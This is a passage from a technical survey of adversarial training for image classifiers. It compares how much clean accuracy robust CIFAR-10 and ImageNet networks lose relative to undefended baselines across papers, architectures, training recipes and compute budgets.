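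Those two figures are a baseline in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026). Huang, Chen and Lin used the diffusion model to guide the classifier's training as well as to generate images. During training, they gave the diffusion model a slightly noisy copy of each image and recorded its internal activations. An extra loss term then pushed the classifier's activations on the attacked image to resemble the recorded ones. On CIFAR-10 this added about 4% to the training time, and the finished classifier doesn't need the diffusion model.

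| Network | Synthetic images | Clean accuracy, without and with the extra term | AutoAttack accuracy, without and with | Drop, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-34-10 | none | 84.62%, 89.18% | 55.27%, 57.71% | 10.2, 5.6 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 1 million | 91.12%, 92.32% | 63.35%, 64.09% | 3.7, 2.5 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 20 million | 92.44%, 93.17% | 67.31%, 67.86% | 2.3, 1.6 |
| ViT-B/2 | 50 million | 94.35%, 95.13% | 71.31%, 72.03% | 0.4, −0.4 |

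The extra term added 4.6 points of clean accuracy without synthetic images but only 0.7 with 20 million, so the benefits of the two uses of the diffusion model overlap. Trained on only the original 50,000 images, the WideResNet-34-10 slightly exceeded the clean accuracy of the 2022 augmentation recipe (88.71%) at almost the same robustness.

In the last row, a single adversarially trained network is more accurate on clean images than the undefended RobustBench network. However, that undefended network is an ordinary WideResNet-28-10 trained on 50,000 images. The best undefended networks reach 99.5%, about 4.4 points more than the adversarially trained one.

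### Combining a robust network with an undefended one

Two entries on RobustBench also exceed 94.78% clean accuracy, but each does so by combining a robust WideResNet-70-16, trained with 50 million synthetic images, with an accurate but undefended ResNet-152. *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing* (2024) reaches 95.23% clean accuracy and 68.06% robust accuracy. *MixedNUTS* (2024) reaches 95.19% clean accuracy and 69.71% robust accuracy.

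Both methods mix the two networks' class probabilities. If p is the robust network's list of probabilities, q the accurate network's, and α the weight on the robust one, the combined output is

αp + (1 − α)q

In the worst case, an attacker makes the accurate network put all its probability on a wrong class. The correct class then wins only if the robust network's margin, its probability for the correct class minus its probability for the wrong one, exceeds (1 − α)/α. This threshold is 0.25 at α = 0.8 and 1 at α = 0.5, which no margin can exceed. The methods mix probabilities instead of raw scores because raw scores have no upper limit, so a fooled network could override the robust one at any weight.

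By the same inequality, the combination classifies a clean image correctly if the accurate network is confidently right and the robust network is wrong by a margin of less than (1 − α)/α. Mixing therefore helps if the robust network tends to be more confident when it is right than when it is wrong.

Adaptive smoothing adds a small third network that sets α for each input, giving the robust network more weight when the input seems to have been attacked. MixedNUTS needs no further training. It transforms the robust network's scores so that wide margins become wider relative to narrow ones, then mixes the two networks' outputs with a fixed weight.

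Without mixing, the two robust networks on the leaderboard that are this size and trained on this much data have about 93.3% clean accuracy and 71% robust accuracy. So mixing adds about two points of clean accuracy and lowers robust accuracy by one to three points.

Both combinations have slightly higher clean accuracy than the 94.78% baseline. The accurate component alone would be a more natural baseline, but RobustBench lists only the combined accuracy. A large ResNet pre-trained on a much bigger image collection typically reaches about 98% on CIFAR-10, and the drop from a component that accurate would be about three points.

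### A network that takes the threat level as an input

Robust networks usually protect against one perturbation budget, ε, and lose the same clean accuracy even when nobody attacks. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (Hou and Liu, 2026) describes a network that takes ε as a second input. A small added module turns ε into a scale and a shift for each channel of the network's intermediate values, so the same weights behave differently at different values of ε. During training, Hou and Liu drew ε from 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8/255, choosing 0 more often than the others in most runs.

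The WideResNet-28-10 reached 94.56% clean accuracy at setting 0, 0.8 points below the undefended network's 95.37%. At setting 8/255, it reached 46.63% accuracy under 20-step PGD. A version trained less often on clean images reached 94.19% and 48.27% on the same two measures.

These pairs join two different settings, so whoever runs the network must know whether an attack is under way, and how strong it is, before classifying an image. The results for a ResNet-18 show what happens when the setting is wrong:

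| ResNet-18 | Clean accuracy | Under 20-step PGD at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 95.09% | 0.00% |
| PGD-trained at 8/255 | 84.07% | 43.10% |
| Conditioned network, setting 0 | 93.85% | 11.68% |
| Conditioned network, setting 8/255 | 87.44% | 45.16% |

A defender would not know the attacker's perturbation budget, so the safe choice is to leave the setting at 8/255. Clean accuracy then drops by 7.7 points, which is less than the 11.0 under ordinary PGD training but much more than the 1.2 at setting 0. Hou and Liu leave the problem of an unknown threat level to future work.

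The robustness is also weaker than the PGD figures suggest. Under AutoAttack at 8/255, the conditioned WideResNet-28-10 had 24.47% accuracy, compared with 37.51% for the same architecture trained only at 8/255, which had 86.40% clean accuracy. Hou and Liu's own AutoAttack results at 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 contradict their claim that their network matches or beats the specialized networks under every attack they tried. Even 37.51% is low for plain PGD training. Gowal and colleagues measured 50.80% for this architecture with early stopping, using a similarly strong set of attacks.

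## 2021–2026: modern convolutional networks and vision transformers on ImageNet

The ResNet-50 that Salman and colleagues adversarially trained at 4/255 in 2020 reached about 64% clean accuracy, 11.9 points less than with standard training. By 2023 the best adversarially trained networks reached 78% to 79%, more than an undefended ResNet-50. The same advances in architecture and training had also raised undefended accuracy to 83% or 84%, so the drop shrank by much less than the clean accuracy of adversarially trained networks rose. For most networks trained only on ImageNet-1k, the drop is still roughly six to eight points.

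Most of the newer results come from three families of networks. A vision transformer (ViT) splits an image into patches, here usually 16 by 16 pixels, and uses attention to let every patch draw on information from every other patch. The Swin transformer limits attention to small windows and merges patches along the way, so its later layers work at a coarser scale. ConvNeXt is a convolutional network without attention, made by modernizing a ResNet with ideas from Swin. A letter after the name gives the size, from T (tiny) through S and B to L (large).

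### Ten pairs from ARES-Bench

For ARES-Bench, Liu and colleagues used already trained versions of most of the undefended networks. They trained the robust networks themselves, except for seven that other groups had released. During training they used the same attack as Salman and colleagues, three-step PGD with ε = 4/255 and steps of 2ε/3. They trained the ResNets for 95 epochs with ordinary gradient descent, and the ConvNeXts and transformers for 300 epochs with AdamW, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight.

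The clean accuracies below are for all 50,000 validation images. The AutoAttack column is for a random 1,000 of them.

| Network | Undefended | Adversarially trained | Drop | Ratio of error rates | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.9% | 66.1% | 9.8 | 1.4 | 34.1% |
| ResNet-101 | 77.3% | 70.4% | 6.9 | 1.3 | 42.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 78.2% | 72.4% | 5.8 | 1.3 | 46.7% |
| ConvNeXt-S | 83.2% | 76.1% | 7.1 | 1.4 | 54.3% |
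| ConvNeXt-B | 83.8% | 77.1% | 6.7 | 1.4 | 56.8% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 84.3% | 78.1% | 6.2 | 1.4 | 60.1% |
| Swin-S | 83.2% | 75.8% | 7.4 | 1.4 | 55.6% |
| Swin-B | 83.4% | 76.8% | 6.6 | 1.4 | 57.3% |
| ViT-S | 74.4% | 70.2% | 4.2 | 1.2 | 43.7% |
| ViT-B | 75.8% | 73.4% | 2.4 | 1.1 | 49.7% |

Within each family, larger networks lose less clean accuracy and are more robust. The ConvNeXts and Swins all make about 1.4 times as many errors on clean images after adversarial training as after standard training. The ratio was similar, 1.4 to 1.6, for the ten architectures that Salman and colleagues trained against ℓ2 perturbations.

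The ResNet-50 lost 9.8 points here and 11.9 in 2020, although the accuracies of the undefended networks differ by only 0.1 points. The training recipe probably explains most of the difference. Liu and colleagues trained their robust ResNets with the same data augmentation, label smoothing and weight averaging as the transformers, but the accuracy of the undefended ResNet-50 comes from the older recipe without heavy augmentation. That network would probably be more accurate if trained with these additions, so the drops in the ResNet rows are likely too small.

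The ViT rows have a similar problem, and its effect is larger. An undefended ViT-B, at 75.8%, is no better than a ResNet-50. The undefended ViT-L in the same benchmark is slightly worse, at 75.2%, though it has more than three times as many weights. But the same ViT-B reaches 83.6% in ARES-Bench after self-supervised pre-training, in which the network first learns to fill in hidden parts of images. Measured from that baseline, the robust ViT-B loses 10.2 points instead of 2.4.

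Mixing up the two image sets causes a smaller error. The benchmark's robustness results also list clean accuracy, but on the 1,000 images, where the ResNet-50 scores 67.0% instead of the 66.1% it scores on the full set. The ViT-B scores 1.3 points higher on the 1,000 images and the ConvNeXt-S 1.2 points higher, while the Swin-B scores 0.2 points lower. Subtracting these figures from undefended accuracies on the full set usually understates the drop, by up to about a point.

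### What the training recipe contributes

Liu and colleagues also trained a Swin-S repeatedly, adding one technique each time. RandAugment applies random distortions to each image, such as a change in contrast or a slant. Mixup blends pairs of images. Label smoothing replaces the certain label "100% goldfinch" with a slightly less certain one. These accuracies are for the 1,000-image sample.

| Swin-S, adversarially trained | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
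|---|---|---|
| None of the techniques | 73.9% | 48.7% |
| + RandAugment | 74.5% | 49.7% |
| + Mixup | 76.4% | 54.9% |
| + label smoothing | 76.9% | 55.4% |
| + weight averaging | 76.6% | 55.6% |

Together the techniques added 2.7 points of clean accuracy and 6.9 points of robust accuracy, and Mixup accounted for most of both gains. The smaller changes are within sampling error. Weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small, lowered robust accuracy at every setting tested.

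Better training recipes raised robustness on both datasets, but clean accuracy rose only on ImageNet and stayed roughly the same on CIFAR-10. The drop in clean accuracy on ImageNet did not necessarily shrink by 2.7 points, because similar techniques also account for part of the undefended Swin-S's 83.2%. Measuring how the drop changed would require changing the recipe for both networks together.

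### A light recipe for transformers

*A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal, 2022) examines adversarial training for four architectures. The study began with XCiT, a transformer whose attention relates feature channels instead of image patches. With ordinary training, XCiT is six points more accurate than a ResNet-50. But when its small version, XCiT-S12, was trained adversarially with the usual transformer recipe, it had only 28.70% robust accuracy, while a comparable ResNet-50 from an earlier study had 35.51%.

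The usual recipe includes heavy augmentation with RandAugment, Mixup, CutMix (which pastes part of one image into another) and Random Erasing (which blanks out a rectangle). Debenedetti and colleagues trained small XCiT networks on 100 of the ImageNet classes with every combination of the four. Clean accuracy was 56.64% with all four and 66.78% with none, and robust accuracy was also higher with none.

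Their light recipe has three parts:

1. Raise the perturbation budget gradually from 0 to 4/255 over the first ten epochs.
2. Use only basic augmentation: random cropping, flipping and small colour changes.
3. Set the weight decay to 0.5, ten times the usual value.

On the full dataset, the recipe raised the XCiT-S12's AutoAttack accuracy from 28.70% to 41.78%, with 9.4 of the 13.1 points coming from the lighter augmentation. Clean accuracy rose only from 71.68% to 72.34%. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest that adversarial training is already hard to fit, and that heavy augmentation uses up capacity without improving results on new images.

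They then trained undefended versions of each architecture with both recipes. DeiT-S is a ViT-S with a different training scheme, and PoolFormer replaces attention with averaging over neighbouring patches. In the table, "light" and "heavy" refer to the recipe of the undefended network. The robust networks all used the light recipe, except that the PoolFormer kept the usual weight decay because training collapsed with a weight decay of 0.5.

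| Network | Adversarially trained | Undefended, light | Drop | Undefended, heavy | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCiT-S12 | 72.34% | 78.96% | 6.6 | 80.53% | 8.2 |
| DeiT-S | 66.80% | 73.38% | 6.6 | 74.61% | 7.8 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 71.64% | 77.70% | 6.1 | 79.87% | 8.2 |
| PoolFormer-M12 | 66.16% | 75.74% | 9.6 | 76.84% | 10.7 |

The light recipe helps the robust networks but lowers the accuracy of the undefended ones by 1.1 to 2.2 points. The drop therefore looks smaller when both networks use the light recipe than when each uses the recipe that suits it. Both comparisons are defensible. The first isolates the effect of the perturbations, and the second is closer to what a user gives up by choosing a robust network.

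All of these drops may be slightly too large. The robust networks' accuracies are consistent with testing on RobustBench's 5,000 validation images, where every accuracy is a multiple of 0.02%. A figure such as 80.53% is not, so the undefended networks must have been tested on a different set of images, probably the full 50,000. On the full set, Liu and colleagues measured 73.3% for the robust XCiT-S12, about one point higher than the 72.34% above.

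Debenedetti and colleagues also trained two larger versions. The robust XCiT-M12 has 74.04% clean and 45.24% robust accuracy, and the XCiT-L12 has 73.76% and 47.60%. Undefended versions trained for 100 epochs reached 80.36% (S12), 81.71% (M12) and 82.65% (L12), so clean accuracy dropped by 8.0, 7.7 and 8.9 points. The researchers round this to a loss of about 10%. Larger size did not consistently reduce the drop, possibly because the L12 needed a stronger training attack. The researchers trained the smaller networks against a single-step attack, but the L12 trained that way had only 43.78% robust accuracy, so they switched to two steps for that model.

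ARES-Bench gives a larger drop of 9.1 points (82.4% to 73.3%) for the small XCiT, but it probably compares networks of different sizes. It lists its XCiT-S with 45 million weights, while the robust XCiT-S12 has 26 million. The medium and large XCiT rows have the same problem (80 million against 46 million, and 180 million against 104 million), so at least some of each drop comes from comparing a robust network with a larger undefended one.

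### A trained starting point and a convolutional stem

Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, found that heavy augmentation does work in adversarial training if training starts from the weights of an undefended network already trained on ImageNet-1k, instead of from random weights. Such a network has no robustness, but its low loss on ordinary images gets it through the difficult first epochs.

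Their second change was to the stem, the first layers of the network. A standard ViT turns each 16-by-16-pixel patch into a list of numbers in one step, with no overlap between patches. A convolutional stem shrinks the image gradually through several layers of small, overlapping filters. Singh and colleagues used an existing four-layer stem for the ViT and designed a two-layer one for ConvNeXt, whose patches are only 4 by 4 pixels. The new stems increase the number of weights by 0.1% in ConvNeXt-T and 3.3% in ViT-S.

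The training attack was a two-step version of AutoAttack's PGD, which adjusts its own step size, with a perturbation limit of 4/255. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under AutoAttack, and each row adds one change to the row above.

| Training | ConvNeXt-T | ConvNeXt-T, new stem | ViT-S | ViT-S, new stem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random start, basic augmentation, 50 epochs | 64.0%, 37.1% | 64.2%, 37.6% | 61.5%, 31.8% | 62.8%, 34.4% |
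| + trained starting point | 69.4%, 41.6% | 69.1%, 42.2% | 66.8%, 39.1% | 71.2%, 44.3% |
| + heavy augmentation | 71.0%, 46.5% | 69.1%, 47.5% | 65.2%, 39.2% | 69.9%, 44.0% |
| + 300 epochs instead of 50 | 72.4%, 48.6% | 72.7%, 49.5% | 69.2%, 44.0% | 72.5%, 48.1% |

Starting from pretrained weights raised clean accuracy by 5 to 8 points, more than any other change. Heavy augmentation raised robust accuracy by about five points for the ConvNeXts but did not help the ViTs until they trained for longer. These results largely settle the disagreement with the light recipe of Debenedetti and colleagues, which dropped heavy augmentation. They trained from random weights for about 100 epochs, and both groups found that a ConvNeXt-T fails to train with heavy augmentation from random weights, so they were right to drop it in that setting.

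The new stem barely changed the ConvNeXt's clean accuracy but raised the ViT-S's by 3.3 points. It also improved robustness to types of perturbation not used in training, with the ConvNeXt-T's accuracy under an ℓ2 attack rising from 38.0% to 48.4%.

Singh and colleagues report the clean accuracy of the undefended networks they used as starting points for the versions with the new stem. The three small ones (the two in the table and a ConvNeXt laid out like a ViT) averaged 79.8% before adversarial training and 71.8% after 300 epochs of it, a drop of 8.0 points. Four larger networks averaged 81.9% before and 74.7% after, a drop of 7.2. These undefended networks are better baselines than most because they used the same architecture, the same images and heavy augmentation. However, the robust networks had more training in total, since they started from the trained undefended ones. The undefended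 networks were also 0.5 to 1.1 points less accurate than the standard versions with the old stem, perhaps because the new stem was trained for only 50 or 100 epochs.

Measured accuracy also depends on the size of the test images. Singh and colleagues trained a ConvNeXt-B with the new stem on images 224 pixels wide. When they tested it at 256 pixels instead of 224, clean accuracy rose from 75.9% to 76.9%, and robust accuracy rose from 56.1% to 57.3%, even though a larger image gives the attacker more pixels to change. At 288 pixels, clean accuracy was 77.7%. Undefended networks also benefit from larger test images, so a drop in clean accuracy from adversarial training means little unless both networks are tested at the same image size.

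They also took robust networks trained at 4/255 and continued training them for 25 epochs at 8/255. The ConvNeXt-B's clean accuracy fell 3.6 points, from 75.3% to 71.7%, while the ResNet-50 in Salman and colleagues' 2020 measurements lost 9.3 points from the same doubling of the perturbation budget. The ConvNeXt-B's robust accuracy at 8/255 was 33.2%, against 19.7% for that ResNet-50.

### Transformers against convolutional networks

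Transformers and convolutional networks lose about the same clean accuracy under similar recipes, although ViTs have the two smallest drops in the ARES-Bench table. Under those recipes, the gaps between the two kinds of network are a few tenths of a point, about the size of the measurement error. Liu and colleagues trained Swins and ConvNeXts for 300 epochs with the same optimizer and augmentation. Swin-S lost 7.4 points and ConvNeXt-S lost 7.1, while Swin-B lost 6.6 and ConvNeXt-B lost 6.7. With the light recipe, ConvNeXt-T lost 6.1 points, and XCiT-S12 and DeiT-S each lost 6.6. With a trained starting point and the new stem, the robust ConvNeXt-T and ViT-S ended within 0.2 points of each other.

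There is better evidence that modern networks of both kinds lose less than the older ResNets. Debenedetti and colleagues adversarially trained networks on ImageNet at 8/255, then trained them further on two smaller image datasets. On Caltech-101, a set of everyday objects, the XCiT-S12 lost 2.8 points relative to an undefended version and the ResNet-50 lost 5.6. On a set of flower photographs, they lost 8.8 and 11.8 points.

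In *RobustART* (2021), a benchmark of many architectures with aligned training settings, adversarial training raised the clean accuracy of transformers and lowered that of convolutional networks. Half of the training images were adversarial, at the very small budget of 0.5/255. *RobustART* describes adversarial examples with heavier augmentation, which ViTs normally need, as too difficult for the network to fit. The transformers' gain therefore probably came from the extra variety in the training images, which ordinary augmentation can also provide. This fits with the small drops in ViT clean accuracy in ARES-Bench, where the undefended networks were weak.

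The training recipe matters far more than the choice between attention and convolution. All the networks below are ViT-Bs adversarially trained at 4/255. *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (2022) trained for only ten epochs, first with a plain recipe and then with two changes to it. *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training* (2022) trained from random weights with two-step PGD and produced the most robust ViT-B of its time.

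| ViT-B | Epochs of adversarial training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers*, plain recipe | 10 | 62.34% | 28.81% |
| The same, with two changes | 10 | 69.10% | 34.62% |
| Singh and colleagues, trained starting point | 50 | 73.32% | 50.02% |
| Liu and colleagues | 300 | 73.4% | 49.7% |
| Singh and colleagues, new stem | 250 | 76.30% | 54.66% |
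| *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training* | 300 | 76.62% | 53.50% |

Clean accuracy varies by 14 points for nearly the same architecture at the same perturbation budget, which is more than the drop from adversarial training in most of the comparisons above. The two changes that raised the ten-epoch ViT-B by 6.8 points raised a ten-epoch Swin-B by only 1.0, from 73.33% to 74.36%. Swin depends less on the training recipe, so researchers using a short schedule can easily conclude that one transformer suits adversarial training and another does not.

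The accuracy of undefended networks depends just as much on how they are trained. In *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components* (2022), an undefended ConvNeXt-T trained on a short schedule reached 71.8% on 1,000 images, about the same as the other architectures in the study, although ConvNeXt is normally clearly more accurate than ResNet. Singh and colleagues' adversarially trained ConvNeXt-T reached 72.4% on clean images, so comparing the two would misleadingly suggest that adversarial training doesn't reduce clean accuracy.

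### Billions of web images

All of the robust networks so far trained on the 1.28 million images of ImageNet-1k. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, extended adversarial training to DataComp-1B, a public collection of more than a billion web images. To make this affordable, their method, AdvXL, does most of the training on very small images:

1. Train on 5.12 billion samples, counting repeats, at 84 by 84 pixels.
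2. Continue with 38.4 million samples at 224 by 224 pixels, equal to about 30 passes through ImageNet-1k.
3. Finish with 6.4 million samples at 336 by 336 pixels, equal to about five passes.

The attack takes two or three steps. The first stage contains as many samples as 4,000 ImageNet epochs, but its images are 84 pixels wide and have about a seventh as many pixels as images 224 pixels wide, so it processes as many pixels as roughly 560 ordinary epochs.

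Their ViT-g, a giant transformer, has 83.9% clean accuracy and 71.0% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255. The previous record holder, a Swin-L, had 11.4 points lower robust accuracy and about five points lower clean accuracy. A smaller ViT-H had the same clean accuracy as the ViT-g and 69.8% robust accuracy. Extra images had also raised both clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

Among the ten undefended networks in the ARES-Bench table, only the ConvNeXt-L, at 84.3%, is more accurate than this robust ViT-g. This comparison probably understates the drop, because the ViT-g is much larger and has trained on far more images. Extra data improves undefended networks too. For example, the ConvNeXt-L reaches 86.6% after pre-training on a larger set of 14 million labelled images. A fair measurement needs an undefended ViT-g trained on the same web images, which would probably be more accurate than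 the pre-trained ConvNeXt-L.

### The leaderboard and the newest work

AdvXL is missing from the list of downloadable ImageNet networks that Croce and colleagues maintain for RobustBench. In the version stored in May 2026, the top entry was a Swin-L from a 2023 paper called *MIMIR*, with 78.62% clean and 59.68% robust accuracy. Liu and colleagues' Swin-L came second with 78.92% and 59.56%, a difference within sampling error. The only network above 80% clean accuracy mixes a robust Swin-L with an undefended ConvNeXt, using the MixedNUTS method already tried on CIFAR-10. It has 81.48% clean and 58.50% robust accuracy, so on ImageNet, too, mixing adds two to three points of clean accuracy and lowers robust accuracy by about one point.

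A Swin-L modified with MeanSparse ranks third, with 78.80% clean accuracy. MeanSparse suppresses small variations in the intermediate values of an already trained robust network. Bunzel lists the modified model's robust accuracy as 62.12%, which would put it first, but RobustBench lists 58.92%.

Liu and colleagues' networks were still in use as leading examples of robust networks in late 2026. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used Liu and colleagues' ConvNeXt-L, Swin-L, ResNet-101 and ViT-B to test whether robust networks classify images as people do. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two of the networks confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two answers. Each network's choices matched an individual person's about half the time, no better than guessing, while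 the majority choice of the other participants matched that person's 85% to 87% of the time.

On pictures made so that two other networks would disagree about them, all four networks did better than chance but agreed with people less often than people agreed with each other. Because the pictures were selected this way, the results are weak evidence about ordinary photographs. One hope for adversarial training has been that a network loses clean accuracy because it stops using patterns that people cannot see. Even if that is true, the patterns it keeps are still not the ones people use.

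## How unequal training budgets change the measured drop

Three groups have measured clean ImageNet accuracy for both an undefended and an adversarially trained ViT-B/16 (a ViT-B with 16-pixel patches). The drop was 2.4 points in Liu and colleagues' results, 6.5 points in *RobustART* (Tang, Gong and colleagues, 2021), and 15.7 points in *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025). A larger perturbation budget normally lowers clean accuracy more, but here the largest drop came with the smallest budget.

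| Group | Budget | Undefended ViT-B/16 | Adversarially trained | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awad and colleagues | 2/255 | 83.8% | 68.2% | 15.7 |
| Liu and colleagues | 4/255 | 75.8% | 73.4% | 2.4 |
| Tang and colleagues | 8/255 | 66.6% | 60.1% | 6.5 |

The undefended networks differ by 17 points in clean accuracy, more than the robust ones do. Liu and colleagues used an undefended network trained from scratch on ImageNet-1k, Tang and colleagues trained theirs with the same plain recipe as the robust network, and Awad and colleagues downloaded published weights.

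### Newer recipes for old architectures

Researchers have kept finding better ways to train ResNets. In *ResNet strikes back* (2021), Wightman, Touvron and Jégou trained an ordinary ResNet-50 for 600 epochs with modern augmentation and reached 80.4% accuracy on ImageNet, over four points more than the usual figure. Torchvision, PyTorch's image library, now offers older and newer weights for both ResNet-50 and WRN-50-2. Accuracy rises from 76.1% with the older weights to 80.9% with the newer ones for ResNet-50, and from 78.5% to 81.6% for WRN-50-2.

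The table compares these baselines with two robust networks that Liu and colleagues trained at 4/255, a ResNet-50 with 66.1% clean accuracy and a WRN-50-2 with 70.1%.

| Undefended baseline | ResNet-50 | Drop | WRN-50-2 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salman and colleagues, 2020 | 75.8% | 9.7 | 77.0% | 6.9 |
| Torchvision, older weights | 76.1% | 10.0 | 78.5% | 8.4 |
| ARES-Bench | 75.9% | 9.8 | 81.5% | 11.4 |
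| *ResNet strikes back* | 80.4% | 14.3 | – | – |
| Torchvision, newer weights | 80.9% | 14.8 | 81.6% | 11.5 |

The robust networks are the same in every row, but the choice of baseline changes the drop by about five points for each architecture. An old baseline makes the drop look small because it understates the accuracy the architecture can reach without a defence.

Mixing old and new baselines can also reverse a comparison between architectures. In the ARES-Bench row, only the WRN-50-2 baseline has the accuracy of a new training recipe, and this wider network seems to lose 1.6 points more than the narrower one. In the rows where both baselines are the same age, it loses about two to three points less.

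Better recipes also helped robust ResNets, but less than they helped undefended ones. Liu and colleagues' robust ResNet-50 is 1.9 points more accurate on clean images than the one Salman and colleagues released in 2020, while the undefended ResNet-50 improved by more than four points. The drop for this architecture, measured with the best recipe of each period, therefore grew from about 12 points to more than 14.

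### Pre-training on a larger image set

Many published undefended networks were pretrained on ImageNet-21k, the full collection of about 14 million images in some 21,000 classes from which ImageNet-1k was drawn. ARES-Bench includes versions of its main architectures pretrained this way. The table gives the clean accuracy of each undefended network, with the drop to the robust network in brackets.

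| Network | Adversarially trained | Undefended, from scratch | Undefended, pre-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 70.2% | 74.4% (4.2) | 81.4% (11.2) |
| ViT-B | 73.4% | 75.8% (2.4) | 84.6% (11.2) |
| Swin-S | 75.8% | 83.2% (7.4) | 83.3% (7.5) |
| Swin-B | 76.8% | 83.4% (6.6) | 85.1% (8.3) |
| Swin-L | 78.7% | – | 86.3% (7.6) |
| ConvNeXt-S | 76.1% | 83.2% (7.1) | 84.6% (8.5) |
| ConvNeXt-B | 77.1% | 83.8% (6.7) | 85.8% (8.7) |
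| ConvNeXt-L | 78.1% | 84.3% (6.2) | 86.6% (8.5) |

The ViTs have the smallest drops in the table when compared with undefended networks trained from scratch, but the largest when compared with pre-trained ones. Pre-training raises the clean accuracy of the undefended ViT-S by 7.0 points and the ViT-B by 8.8, but that of the Swins and ConvNeXts by at most 2.3. A plain ViT has no built-in preference for patterns among neighbouring pixels, so it needs many images or heavy augmentation to learn them. Liu and colleagues suspect that adversarial examples act as augmentation for the ViT, compensating for this weakness. That would explain why the robust ViT-B comes so close to the undefended one trained from scratch.

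The drop also depends less on network size when it is measured from the pre-trained baselines, where it is 8.5, 8.7 and 8.5 points for the three sizes. Measured from baselines trained from scratch, it shrinks from 7.1 points for ConvNeXt-S to 6.2 for ConvNeXt-L.

Both columns mismeasure the drop for the ViTs. The baselines trained from scratch are weak, which makes the drop look too small. The pre-trained baselines processed about eleven times as many images in training as the robust networks did, which makes it look too large.

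One remedy is to give the robust network the same pre-training. Liu and colleagues adversarially trained one Swin-B from ImageNet-21k weights and another from random weights, then tested both on 1,000 images. The pre-trained network had 77.5% clean accuracy and 57.4% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 76.6% and 57.3% for the other. Pre-training mainly shortened training, since the pre-trained network was about as robust after 100 epochs as the other was after 300.

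Ordinary pre-training thus added about 0.9 points of clean accuracy to the robust Swin-B, a difference within sampling error, and 1.7 points to the undefended one. The drop is roughly 7.4 points if both networks start from ImageNet-21k weights, slightly more than the 6.6 points when both are trained from scratch. Singh and colleagues likewise found ImageNet-21k weights no better than ImageNet-1k weights as a starting point. Liu and colleagues observed that clean accuracy first fell during adversarial training and then only partly recovered, which suggests that the network forgets part of what it learned.

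Other kinds of pre-training did no better. Starting the Swin-B from SimMIM, which trains a network to fill in hidden parts of images, gave 77.2% clean accuracy and slightly lower robust accuracy. Starting a ViT-B from CLIP, which trains a network to match pictures with captions, gave 69.0% clean accuracy, compared with 74.7% from random weights.

For Swin-L, ARES-Bench has only a pre-trained baseline, so the meaning of its 7.6-point drop depends on whether the robust version also started from pre-trained weights, which Liu and colleagues do not state directly. They write in their conclusion that ImageNet-21k weights let them reach record robustness with a larger model at moderate cost, and Swin-L is their most robust network, which suggests that it did. But they give 300 epochs as the schedule for networks without pre-trained weights, and Reznik and colleagues list the robust Swin-L as trained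 for 300 epochs, which suggests that it did not.

The comparison is close to matched if the adversarially trained Swin-L started from ImageNet-21k weights, but 7.6 points overstates the drop if it started from random weights. Pre-training added 1.7 points to the undefended Swin-B and 2.3 to the undefended ConvNeXt-L, so the drop would probably be between five and six points against a Swin-L baseline trained from scratch.

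### Equal epochs and equal computation

A k-step attack adds k gradient computations to every weight update, so the cost of adversarial training in ordinary epochs is about

epochs × (k + 1)

The formula leaves out smaller expenses, such as the extra clean images that the TRADES loss processes.

| Robust network | Attack steps (k) | Epochs | Cost in ordinary epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salman and colleagues, ResNet-50 | 3 | 90 | 360 |
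| Liu and colleagues, ResNet-50 | 3 | 95 | 380 |
| Singh and colleagues, ConvNeXt-T | 2 | 300 | 900 |
| Liu and colleagues, Swin-B | 3 | 300 | 1,200 |
| Tang and colleagues, ResNet-50 | 20 | 100 | 2,100 |
| *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 | 10 | 2,400 | 26,400 |

Salman and colleagues measured an 11.9-point drop for ResNet-50 at 4/255 after training both networks for 90 epochs, but the robust one used four times as much computation. Equalizing the computation would have required training the undefended network for 360 epochs or the robust one for about 22. Either change would probably widen the gap, because longer training tends to help an undefended network if the augmentation is strong enough, and a robust network would be undertrained after 22 epochs.

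In Shafahi and colleagues' 2019 experiments at 4/255, conventional two-step PGD training took about three and a half times as long as their "free" method, and the ResNet-50's drop in clean accuracy was 3.9 points smaller with PGD. That gap may not come from training time alone, because the free method also repeats each batch several times in a row.

Singh and colleagues trained robust networks for 50 and for 300 epochs with an otherwise unchanged recipe, which allows a cleaner estimate. Their two-step attack triples the computation per epoch, so an undefended ConvNeXt-T trained for 300 epochs uses as much computation as a robust one trained for 100. They did not train a robust ConvNeXt-T for 100 epochs, but its clean accuracy should lie between the 71.0% they measured at 50 epochs and the 72.4% at 300. Comparing at equal computation instead of equal epochs therefore adds at most 1.4 points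 to the drop, whatever the undefended network's accuracy. For a ViT-S, whose clean accuracy rose from 65.2% to 69.2%, it could add up to 4.0 points.

These figures leave out the cost of the starting point. All the networks trained for 300 epochs began from the weights of a finished undefended network, and this start raised clean accuracy more than the longer schedule did:

| Network | Gain in clean accuracy from a trained start | Gain from 300 epochs instead of 50 |
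|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 5.4 | 1.4 |
| ConvNeXt-T, new stem | 4.9 | 3.6 |
| ConvNeXt laid out like a ViT | 7.5 | 4.5 |
| The same, new stem | 7.4 | 0.7 |
| ViT-S | 5.3 | 4.0 |
| ViT-S, new stem | 8.4 | 2.6 |
| Average | 6.5 | 2.8 |

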